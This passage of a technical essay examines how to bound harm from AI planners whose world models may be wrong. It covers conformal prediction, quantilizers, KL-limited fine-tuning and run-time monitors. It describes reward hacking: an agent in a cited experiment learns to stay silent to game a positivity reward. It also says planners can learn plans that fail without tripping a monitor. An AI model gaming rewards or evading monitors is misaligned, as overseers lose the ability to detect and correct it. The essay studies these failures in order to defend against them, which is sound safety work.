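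The robot's planner doesn't meet that condition. The theorem assumes that scenarios come from the same distribution whatever the plan, and that the planner can correctly work out whether a plan succeeds in each scenario. The planner might have thousands of recorded gusts and pedestrian movements, and the bridge route might pass in all of them, because the calculation doesn't include a weight limit. The theorem then limits the risk from wind and pedestrians to 1 per cent, but the route's real risk is 50 per cent, and more wind samples wouldn't reveal this.

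The samples can also be whole environments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses the scenario approach to bound the risk that a policy will fall short of its guarantee in a new environment. It uses a conservative estimate of the policy's result in each sampled environment to allow for uncertainty about that environment. This approach replaces the assumption that reality is in the model set with the assumption that reality comes from the same population as the samples. The new assumption is plausible for the next warehouse in a chain of similar ones, but it makes little sense for a national economy's response to a new kind of AI system, because there is no population of such economies to sample from.

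### Error limits without a correct model

*Conformal prediction* puts a limit on a model's errors without assuming the model is right. Suppose the robot's model predicts its sideways position, and an engineer measures the prediction error on 99 trips that the model hasn't learned from. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, which is 0.4 metres. If the next trip is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most 0.4 metres with probability at least 95 per cent. A worse model would have larger errors and a higher limit, but the 95 per cent guarantee would still hold.

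Conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 past cases to set a limit that errors exceed at most once in a million times. Its guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 4 per cent of trips take place on ice, a limit guaranteed to hold for 95 per cent of trips could still fail on every icy one.

Roboticists have used conformal prediction to build guardrails. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handles a bottle, and a fallback controller takes over when the world model's score for the next actions crosses a threshold, suggesting that they will cause a spill. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the probability of accepting actions that cause a spill is at most a chosen α. This guarantee depends on new trajectories being exchangeable with those used to set the threshold.

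Search breaks exchangeability because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, not a random one. Take the earlier example of a million plans with equal true value and normally distributed errors, and suppose an engineer uses a random sample of them to set a limit on overrating that holds for 95 per cent of all plans. That limit is 1.64 standard deviations, but the plan with the highest predicted value is typically overrated by 4.8 standard deviations, so the limit almost never holds for the plan that the planner picks.

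### Correcting for the planner's choices

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) showed how to restore the guarantee. They consider an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to design one with higher "fitness", such as brighter fluorescence. The model's errors on its training data are a poor guide to its error on the design, because the model helped choose the design. But the engineer knows how the design was chosen, and the way a protein is chosen doesn't affect how brightly it glows. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*.

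The method weights each past case by the probability that the design procedure would choose it, divided by its probability in the original data. It weights the new case in the same way and, to be cautious, treats its unknown error as infinite. If the new case has more than 5 per cent of the total weight, a 95 per cent limit can be infinite, which shows the engineer that the data are inadequate. With 99 past cases whose weights average 1, the new case passes 5 per cent when its weight is more than about 5.2.

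A planner that always takes its top plan is the extreme case. Suppose the past data come from choosing at random among a million plans. Only past cases that used the plan the planner chooses have any weight. A finite 95 per cent limit needs 19 of these, which takes 19 million past cases on average. If the past data could never have included the chosen plan, the theorem doesn't apply.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness, so they could check every design. With a target of 90 per cent, the intervals contained the measured brightness close to 90 per cent of the time, and never more than 92.4 per cent. When there were few training data and the search strongly favoured high predictions, many intervals covered the whole range of possible values. In a second experiment, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy,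 the search that most strongly favoured high predictions gave infinite intervals for more than 17 per cent of designs. These results are encouraging because the guarantee held when the search favoured high predictions, and the very wide intervals showed where there was too little information.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the idea to agents that choose many cases in a row. Their general theorem holds for essentially any joint distribution of the data, but using it requires knowing that distribution and evaluating it for every ordering of the cases. Twenty cases have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Knowing the joint distribution also means knowing how the environment responds to the agent's choices, which is what the planner's models were supposed to describe, so the theorem doesn't in general remove the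 need for a correct model.

When the outcome of a given choice always has the same probabilities, there is no need to know them, because they cancel out of the weights and leave only the agent's own probabilities of making each choice. Prinster and colleagues simplified the calculation by using only the last few steps. In their experiments, the method kept its target coverage over 70 rounds of data collection, while standard methods lost it. Some protein-design intervals were infinite, but limiting how far the agent could shift its choices kept them finite. The underlying conflict, which they call the control-consistency dilemma, is that control causes change while statistics requires consistency.

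These methods give error limits for a policy chosen in advance. Using the limits to choose a policy introduces bias. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate policies, each of which causes harm 10 per cent of the time, and tests each on 50 separate cases. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one policy shows no harm in its tests, and an agent looking for a safe policy would pick that one.

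*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe enough. It caps the ratio of each action's new probability to its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1. The cap starts low and rises until the estimated risk, including an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds a chosen limit. The agent uses the last cap that kept this estimate within the limit. The average harm then exceeds the limit by at most a term that is small if replacing one past case would hardly change the cap.

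In a test on designing sequences of symbols, modelled on biomolecular engineering, more than 80 per cent of the unrestricted agent's proposals became infeasible. Moderate restriction lowered this share and led to slightly better designs, because the agent wasted fewer attempts. But the moderate settings still allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to be infeasible. That rate can be acceptable in a computer simulation of molecules, but the result gives little evidence about whether restriction can keep rare catastrophes rare. The experiments also used approximate weights, because the exact ones take too long to compute.

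### When other people respond

The corrections so far fail if people change their behaviour because of the plan, since the outcome of a given action then changes too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this problem for a robot among pedestrians. A new policy changes how the pedestrians walk, which calls for new data, and the new data change the policy again. The paper proposes updating the policy repeatedly and allowing for the resulting change in their behaviour each time. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly adds an offset to the old error limit before using it for the next policy. If the old limit is 0.4 metres and the change in policy can add at most 0.1 metres to the error, the new limit is 0.5 metres.

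Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study how much data is needed under such feedback. They consider predictors that are performatively stable, like the 20-minute traffic forecast described earlier, and assume that the data can shift by at most L per unit of change in the predictor. Suppose an outcome's probability is a + L × θ, where θ is the prediction that people respond to. The stable prediction is then a/(1 − L). If L is 0.9, an error of 0.01 in a becomes an error of 0.1 in the stable prediction. The data needed for a given accuracy therefore grow as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 takes about four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. If L is 1 or more, they prove that any method that guarantees the target coverage in every such environment must sometimes give a useless answer that includes every possible outcome.

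Another test of the approach used credit-scoring data with simulated applicants who manipulate their applications. As manipulation increased, the coverage of error limits based on old data fell well below the 90 per cent target. Retraining and collecting fresh data kept coverage near the target, though the limits were wider.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, extend the scenario approach in a similar way. Their planner samples scenarios under its current decision, finds the best decision for those samples, puts it into use and samples again. They prove that this converges to a stable decision if the decision influences the scenarios weakly enough, though, like the navigation service's retraining, the procedure has to use unstable decisions along the way. They demonstrate it on a guardrail that blocks prompts meant to get around a language model's safeguards, where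 attackers adapt to what it currently blocks.

| Method | What someone must know | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fannjiang and colleagues | The probability of each choice, given any data the planner might have learned from | The outcome probabilities for a given choice |
| Prinster and colleagues (2024) | The same, for every step so far | The outcome probabilities for a given choice |
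| Prinster and colleagues (2026) | Each policy's action probabilities, and one policy that is safe enough | The outcome probabilities and the mix of situations |
| *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* | A limit on how much a change of policy can change the errors | The distribution of starting conditions |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | A limit on how strongly people respond | The way people respond |

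The planner's own probabilities are often the easiest of these to get. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every text it might produce. The last two methods need a limit on how strongly the world reacts. Past data can suggest such a limit, but the limit also has to hold for policies that nobody has tried.

### The best of a bad lot

When there are no comparable cases to sample, the problem becomes how to allow for theories nobody has thought of, which philosophers of science have long discussed. In *Scientific Inference* (1970), Abner Shimony added a *catch-all hypothesis* to the list of proposed theories, stating that none of the others is true. This makes the list complete, but Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the observations under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't specify one.

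Suppose the listed models have 90 per cent of the prior weight and give an observation a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the catch-all gives it 1 in 100, the catch-all's weight rises from 10 to 53 per cent. If the catch-all gives it 1 in 100,000, that weight falls to 0.1 per cent. There is no basis for choosing between these two probabilities. A worst-case planner could let the catch-all predict anything, but this is the contamination margin again, which doesn't change the ranking of plans if the catch-all's share is the same for each.

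Bas van Fraassen raised a related objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists often accept the theory that best explains the evidence, but they can choose only among the theories they have thought of, and these may be a "bad lot". Believing the best of them requires the further assumption that the truth is probably among them. A guardrail that keeps the best-fitting models relies on the same assumption.

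Peter Lipton replied in 1993 that van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank theories reliably. Lipton argued that reliable ranking requires roughly true background theories, which scientists chose by the same kind of ranking, so the earlier lots can't all have been bad. The reply is good where well-tested background knowledge guides the ranking, as when an engineer compares models of a beam. It is weaker where the ranking reflects only fit to routine data. In the earlier example of two models, the one that fit routine events better badly underestimated the danger of a new action.

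Lipton also noted that scientists can make sure the truth is among the candidates by considering a theory together with its negation. But the negation covers every alternative to the theory, so it makes no definite predictions that a planner could use.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. One of the book's main examples is nineteenth-century work on heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Stanford concluded from this history that many current theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of.

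Ludwig Fahrbach responded in 2011 that the historical sample is misleading. Fahrbach estimated that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and the best theories have been stable since then. This reply is strongest for mature sciences that many people have tested, and predicting how society will respond to advanced AI isn't yet one of them.

Even if Stanford is right, his argument casts more doubt on realizability than on coverage. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for bridges, even though relativity replaced it, because the two theories make almost the same predictions for bridges. An unconceived theory invalidates a guarantee only if it predicts a worse result for the chosen plan than every model in the set. The danger is greatest for plans that depend on untested conditions, where a new theory is most likely to make different predictions.

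### Learning from past omissions

Stanford treats past oversights as evidence about future ones, and a team could do the same for its own model set. After each plan, it could record whether any harmful event occurred that every model had given a negligible probability. Suppose the team recorded no such event in 300 plans. If the chance of one were 1 per cent per plan, this result would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true chance is below 1 per cent.

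This record is more useful than tests on random plans because the planner's search selected every plan in it. The rate therefore already includes the search's tendency to favour overrated plans. The team doesn't need to know how the planner selects plans, as long as the planner, its models and the environment stay the same.

A team that finds an omission in its set of models will usually want to fix it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 plans ran into an omission, and 15 of those omissions were of a kind seen only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, fixing all the known kinds would reduce the rate from 3 per cent to 15/10,000, or 0.15 per cent. But that estimate describes the plans the old planner chose, and a planner with the repaired models will choose different ones, including some that now look best because of the omissions that remain.

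Teams can also look for omissions before anything goes wrong. Suppose two teams review the same model set. The first finds 40 missing mechanisms and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all the missing mechanisms, there are 60, and 10 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the two searches are independent. If the teams share blind spots, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If both teams found the same 30 mechanisms, for example, the estimate of how many remained would be zero.

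A record of omissions is most useful when omissions are frequent and cause little harm, because the team can then safely collect many examples. The chance of a catastrophic omission is much harder to estimate this way. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million per plan, the team would need about three million plans without a catastrophe, all chosen by the same planner with the same models in an unchanged environment.

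## Keeping the planner where the models have been tested

Few teams can collect three million plans. Instead of estimating what the models leave out, a team can keep the planner where tests have shown the models to be accurate. The models then don't have to cover the whole world. Engineers often work this way. For example, a lift is certified up to a maximum load, and a sensor stops it from moving when the load exceeds that limit.

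The simplest calculation for this approach comes from Dalrymple and colleagues. A verified plan's chance of staying safe over n steps is at least (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the models' error rate per step. Suppose the delivery robot takes 100 steps per trip, and its models were wrong at 1 in 10,000 of the steps in its log. The lower bound for a trip is then 0.9999^100, or about 99 per cent. Limiting failures to one in a million trips would require an error rate of about one in 100 million steps.

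However, ε has to hold for the plan the planner chooses, while the log describes earlier trips. Suppose half of the errors in the log happened on loose gravel, which made up only 1 in 2,000 logged steps, and the models were wrong at 1 in 10 of those steps. For a new plan with 20 of its 100 steps on gravel, the bound falls to about 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. The planner might well choose such a plan, because models that don't account for how slippery gravel is will overrate any shortcut across it.

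### The errors that a plan meets

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, makes this calculation precise by bounding how far a plan's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves the tightest possible bound for a given limit on the model's errors.

Their proof tracks the *overlap* between two probability distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose that in every state, the model's prediction of the next state overlaps with the truth by at least 1 − ε. The model and reality start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the shared probability moves to the same next states in both, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t.

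If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly, the error in a plan's value is at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An ε of 0.001 allows an error of about 9, and an ε of 0.01 allows about 50. Lobel and Parr show with a simple case that nobody can improve this bound. In the model, a machine earns 1 per step forever, while in reality it breaks down for good with probability ε at each step. The older version of the lemma allows an error of 99 for ε = 0.01 and 198 for ε = 0.02, although no error can exceed 100.

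In this form of the lemma, ε has to hold in every state, so the model's error on gravel ruins the bound even for a plan that avoids gravel. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) instead weights each error by how often the plan visits the situation where it occurs. This weighted error can be estimated from logged data by comparing how often each situation occurs under the plan and in the log. Gravel makes up a fifth of the new plan's steps and 1 in 2,000 of the logged ones, a ratio of 400. The error rate along the plan can therefore be up to 400 times the rate in the log, or 4 per cent; the actual rate in the example is 2 per cent. If the log contained no gravel, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no guarantee.

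Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such ratios to prove a guarantee that holds even when no model in the set is true. How much worse the planner can do than another policy depends on the model's error on the training data, multiplied by the average of the two policies' ratios. The search tends to raise the ratio for the planner's own policy, because the model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the planner is then "encouraged to visit" those regions, as Ross and Bagnell put it.

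Their remedy is to run the chosen policy in the real system, add the results to the data, refit the model and plan again. This removes the ratio for the planner's own policy from the bound, and it worked for aerobatics with a simulated helicopter, but a real helicopter might crash in the early rounds. Dann and colleagues propose training a second agent to search directly for the worst errors, with the model's error at each step as its reward. In simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the second agent also has to act in the real system, because the error is the difference between a prediction and what really happens.

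*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma with two terms. The first is the model's error on its data, which a better model reduces. The second is how far the plan departs from the policy that collected the data, and confining the planner reduces that departure.

### Writing the boundary into the specification

A designer can write the specification so that it requires the planner to stay within the conditions where its models have been tested, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for models built on physical laws. For fundamental physics, this requirement barely restricts the planner. They note that quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems, and a delivery robot, for example, will not get near the conditions where it matters.

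Using the same models to prove that a plan stays inside the boundary is not always circular. Until a plan first crosses the boundary, it is still inside. If the models are accurate everywhere inside, they predict the crossing correctly and the verifier rejects the plan, however wrong the models are outside.

The argument fails when the models are wrong about something inside the boundary. Suppose a warehouse robot's models are accurate as long as its motor stays below 80 degrees. They calculate the temperature from speed and load, and they predict 60 degrees for a certain plan. But none of them includes a blocked air vent, which makes the motor reach 95 degrees. The planner can still use these models to prove that the motor stays below 80 degrees, so the extra requirement has added no protection.

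A thermometer would detect the problem. If the motor never heats up faster than 2 degrees per second and the robot takes 3 seconds to stop, a cut-off at 74 degrees keeps the motor within its limit whether or not the vent is blocked. This relies only on assumptions about the thermometer, the heating rate and the stopping time, all of which an engineer can test on a bench. The boundary is even easier to enforce in the Rohrs example, because the feedback gain K is one of the controller's settings.

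Many boundaries can't be measured with an instrument. The delivery robot's models would be accurate on the bridge if they represented everything that matters there, but no sensor can check whether they do. Designers can instead list the places and conditions they have tested and forbid everything else. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for particular conditions. On the road, it has to keep checking whether visibility, sensor confidence and road conditions are still within those limits. Such a list keeps the vehicle away from unknown dangers in untested conditions, but it doesn't protect against a new danger in a tested place, such as drivers who have learned that the vehicle always gives way.

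The restriction also rules out every good plan outside the list. If the delivery robot may use only its two logged paths, it can get at most 8 per trip, by taking the inland path. The real bridge is worth only 6, so the restriction helps. But if the bridge were sound and worth 12, the restriction would lose the robot 4 per trip until somebody tested the bridge. For a system meant to discover new medicines, most of the useful plans would be untested.

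### Quantilizers

A planner can also stay close to a *base policy* with a good safety record, such as the behaviour of experienced people. Jessica Taylor proposed such a planner, the *quantilizer*, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's plans by predicted value and keeps the top fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities. It then picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to the same probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10 per cent.

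Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Write b(π) for the probability that the base policy uses plan π, and Q(π) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops some plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so Q(π) ≤ b(π)/q for every plan. If h(π) is the plan's expected harm, which is never negative, then

sum of Q(π) × h(π) ≤ (1/q) × sum of b(π) × h(π)

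The models affect only the ranking, and the inequality holds for every ranking. The bound therefore holds even if every model is wrong, and it covers kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

Suppose the base policy picks uniformly at random from a million plans, ten of which are disasters, and the models wrongly rank those ten at the top. A maximin planner always picks a disaster. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10,000 plans, so its chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the base policy's 1 in 100,000. The next table shows how much value a quantilizer gives up when the models are accurate and the plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution.

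| Planner | Largest possible increase in expected harm | Typical value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 times | 2.7 |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 1,000 times | 3.4 |
| Picks the highest-ranked plan | 1,000,000 times | 4.8 |

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) presents the quantilizer as the solution to a worst-case problem. The set contains every pattern of harm whose average under the base policy is at most some number k. All the harm might be in a single plan, so the planner must not make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Within this limit, the planner gets the highest predicted value by giving the top-ranked plans as much probability as it can, as a quantilizer does. The set includes the true pattern of harm as long as the base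 policy's average harm is at most k. A team can estimate that average by sampling the base policy's plans, without having to correct for the planner's search.

The models' errors can also count as harm. If the robot's logged trips came from its base policy, the models are wrong on at most about 1 per cent of that policy's trips. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise this error rate at most tenfold, to about 10 per cent, which gives a usable (1 − ε)^n guarantee for plans chosen after a search.

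### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

The bound holds only if we count harm without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose half of the base policy's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer might pick only from the harmful half. Carey shows that when hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only the base policy has any guarantee.

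The bound also applies to each choice separately, whether the quantilizer chooses a single step or a whole plan. Suppose a disaster requires the same unusual choice at 20 steps in a row, and the base policy makes that choice half the time, so its chance of disaster is about one in a million. A 0.5-quantilizer that picks each step separately could make the choice every time, and disaster would be certain. If it picks whole 20-step plans, it can at most double the risk. The same problem can arise across plans if several harmless plans add up to a harmful result, and MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The proof also assumes that a plan's harm doesn't depend on how often the planner chooses it, which may be false when people adapt to the planner.

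The bound does help with a common worry about systems that aim for good-enough results. Such a system might build a more powerful system to do the job, since that would be good enough. If the base policy would do this once in a billion plans, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10 million plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the reward the agent received differed from the true goal. An agent that maximised this reward did badly on the true goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theorem applied. These quantilizers were neural networks that imitated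 the best human demonstrations, so they only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem.

A quantilizer loses the most capability when people would almost never think of the best plan. If the base policy produces that plan once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in 10 million. Making q small enough to find it reliably would allow expected harm to rise by as much as a billionfold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting optimisation this way "would incur a significant performance cost" and is unlikely to be cost-effective. That judgement is reasonable for scientific discovery but less convincing for tasks where people already produce good plans fairly often, since a 0.01-quantilizer in the table keeps more than half of the attainable value.

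### When the base policy is itself a model

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. In practice, developers usually train a model to imitate people. The bound then limits harm relative to the imitation rather than to the people. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action and the imitation takes it with probability 1 in 10,000. The imitation is almost perfect by the usual training measure, relative entropy, which is only 0.0001 nats here. But a 0.001-quantilizer could take the action with probability up to 1 in 10.

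*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related method for fine-tuning language models, in which developers limit or penalise the new policy's relative entropy from the original model. A q-quantilizer's relative entropy from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q) nats, so a limit of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the imitation is an ideal Bayesian one, limiting the agent's divergence from it may hardly constrain the agent in new situations. The proof adapts the pessimistic copies in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. For each model of how people behave, the Bayesian imitation also includes a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues maximum reward. Observations before the event can't count against the copy, so if describing the event and the reward-seeking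 behaviour adds 20 bits to the program, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight. After the event, the agent can follow the copy forever with a total divergence of about 14 nats, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. More training data help only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

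Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the base policy and the environment. An agent played a teacher and received more reward when a student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. The agent used most of its budget in the first few replies, after which silence was the likely continuation. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept responding this way, so the agent was probably much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

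The experiment confirms that simple, unhuman behaviour can count as only a small departure from a learned base policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-seeking strategies are simple enough to count as equally small departures. Other distance measures can be worse. A total variation limit of 1 per cent would let a planner give 1 per cent probability to a plan that even a perfectly trustworthy base policy would never use.

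Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitation instead, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the demonstrator. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor. If the set includes the true demonstrator, an agent that stays close to this imitation stays at least as close to the demonstrator. This is again a realizability assumption, but about a person's behaviour rather than the whole world. Coverage would also be enough, since for each action the set needs only one model that assigns it a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. The agent has to interrupt people, and nobody knows how to compute the ideal version efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also expect that staying close to human behaviour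 would limit how far the agent could surpass people.

A team can collect real plans from people instead of imitating them. If people write 100 plans and the planner carries out the one with the highest predicted value, its expected harm is at most 100 times that of an average human plan, because the chosen plan can't do more harm than all 100 combined. This is nearly the same tradeoff between predicted value and harm as a 0.01-quantilizer's, but the bound is relative to the people themselves rather than an imitation of them, as long as a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. The drawback is that people must write 100 plans for each one used.

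### Checking the models at run time

A team can let the planner go further beyond tested conditions if someone can stop it when the models begin to fail. ARIA's first thesis and Ammann's 2026 thesis both include run-time monitoring of whether observations still fit the model, as an extra layer of defence.

Suppose the delivery robot's models predict that its wheels slip on 1 to 5 per cent of steps. A monitor can keep a score that starts at 1 on each trip, multiply it by 4 after each slip and by 0.84 after each step without one, and stop the robot if the score reaches 1,000. If any of the models is right, the expected next score is never above the current one, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the monitor ever stops the robot during a trip is at most 1 in 1,000.

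On a new surface where the wheels slip on 20 per cent of steps, the score takes about 50 steps on average to reach 1,000. If there is a steep drop after 30 steps, the alarm will probably come too late. Setting the alarm to go off at a score of 10 shortens the wait to about 20 steps, but allows a false alarm on up to 1 trip in 10. Monitoring many quantities makes this trade-off harder. With 1,000 quantities, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000 requires a score of a million for each, which takes about 100 steps.

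A monitor is most useful when failures start small. In the Rohrs example, the output shows no sign of instability before the gain passes 17, but the instability is slow at first. At a fixed gain of 17.5, an oscillation doubles about every 8 seconds, and at 20 about every 1.3 seconds. An operator who raises the gain gradually has time to notice the oscillation and lower the gain. If the robot just drives onto the bridge, there would be no such warning, but engineers could create one by loading the bridge step by step and measuring how far it bends.

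Some failures produce no misfit until it is too late, as with the earlier model that was wrong only about an action nobody had taken. A monitor also can't detect damage that its sensors don't record. Penalising alarms during training may make this worse, because the planner can learn plans that fail without setting one off.

Monitoring also requires a safe action to take after an alarm. A warehouse robot can stop at almost any moment, but a rocket can't stop halfway to orbit. Relying on monitoring therefore rules out plans that can't be interrupted safely. The system also loses time to false alarms and has to move slowly enough for evidence of a problem to arrive before the harm.

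Monitoring works well with a quantilizer, because the quantilizer's bound applies to any kind of harm, including harm that the monitor misses. Suppose the base policy would cause an accident on 1 in 100,000 trips, and the monitor prevents nine in ten of these, leaving 1 in 1,000,000. A 0.01-quantilizer with the same monitor can raise that rate at most 100-fold, to 1 in 10,000, even if its models give the highest scores to exactly the actions that cause the accidents the monitor misses.
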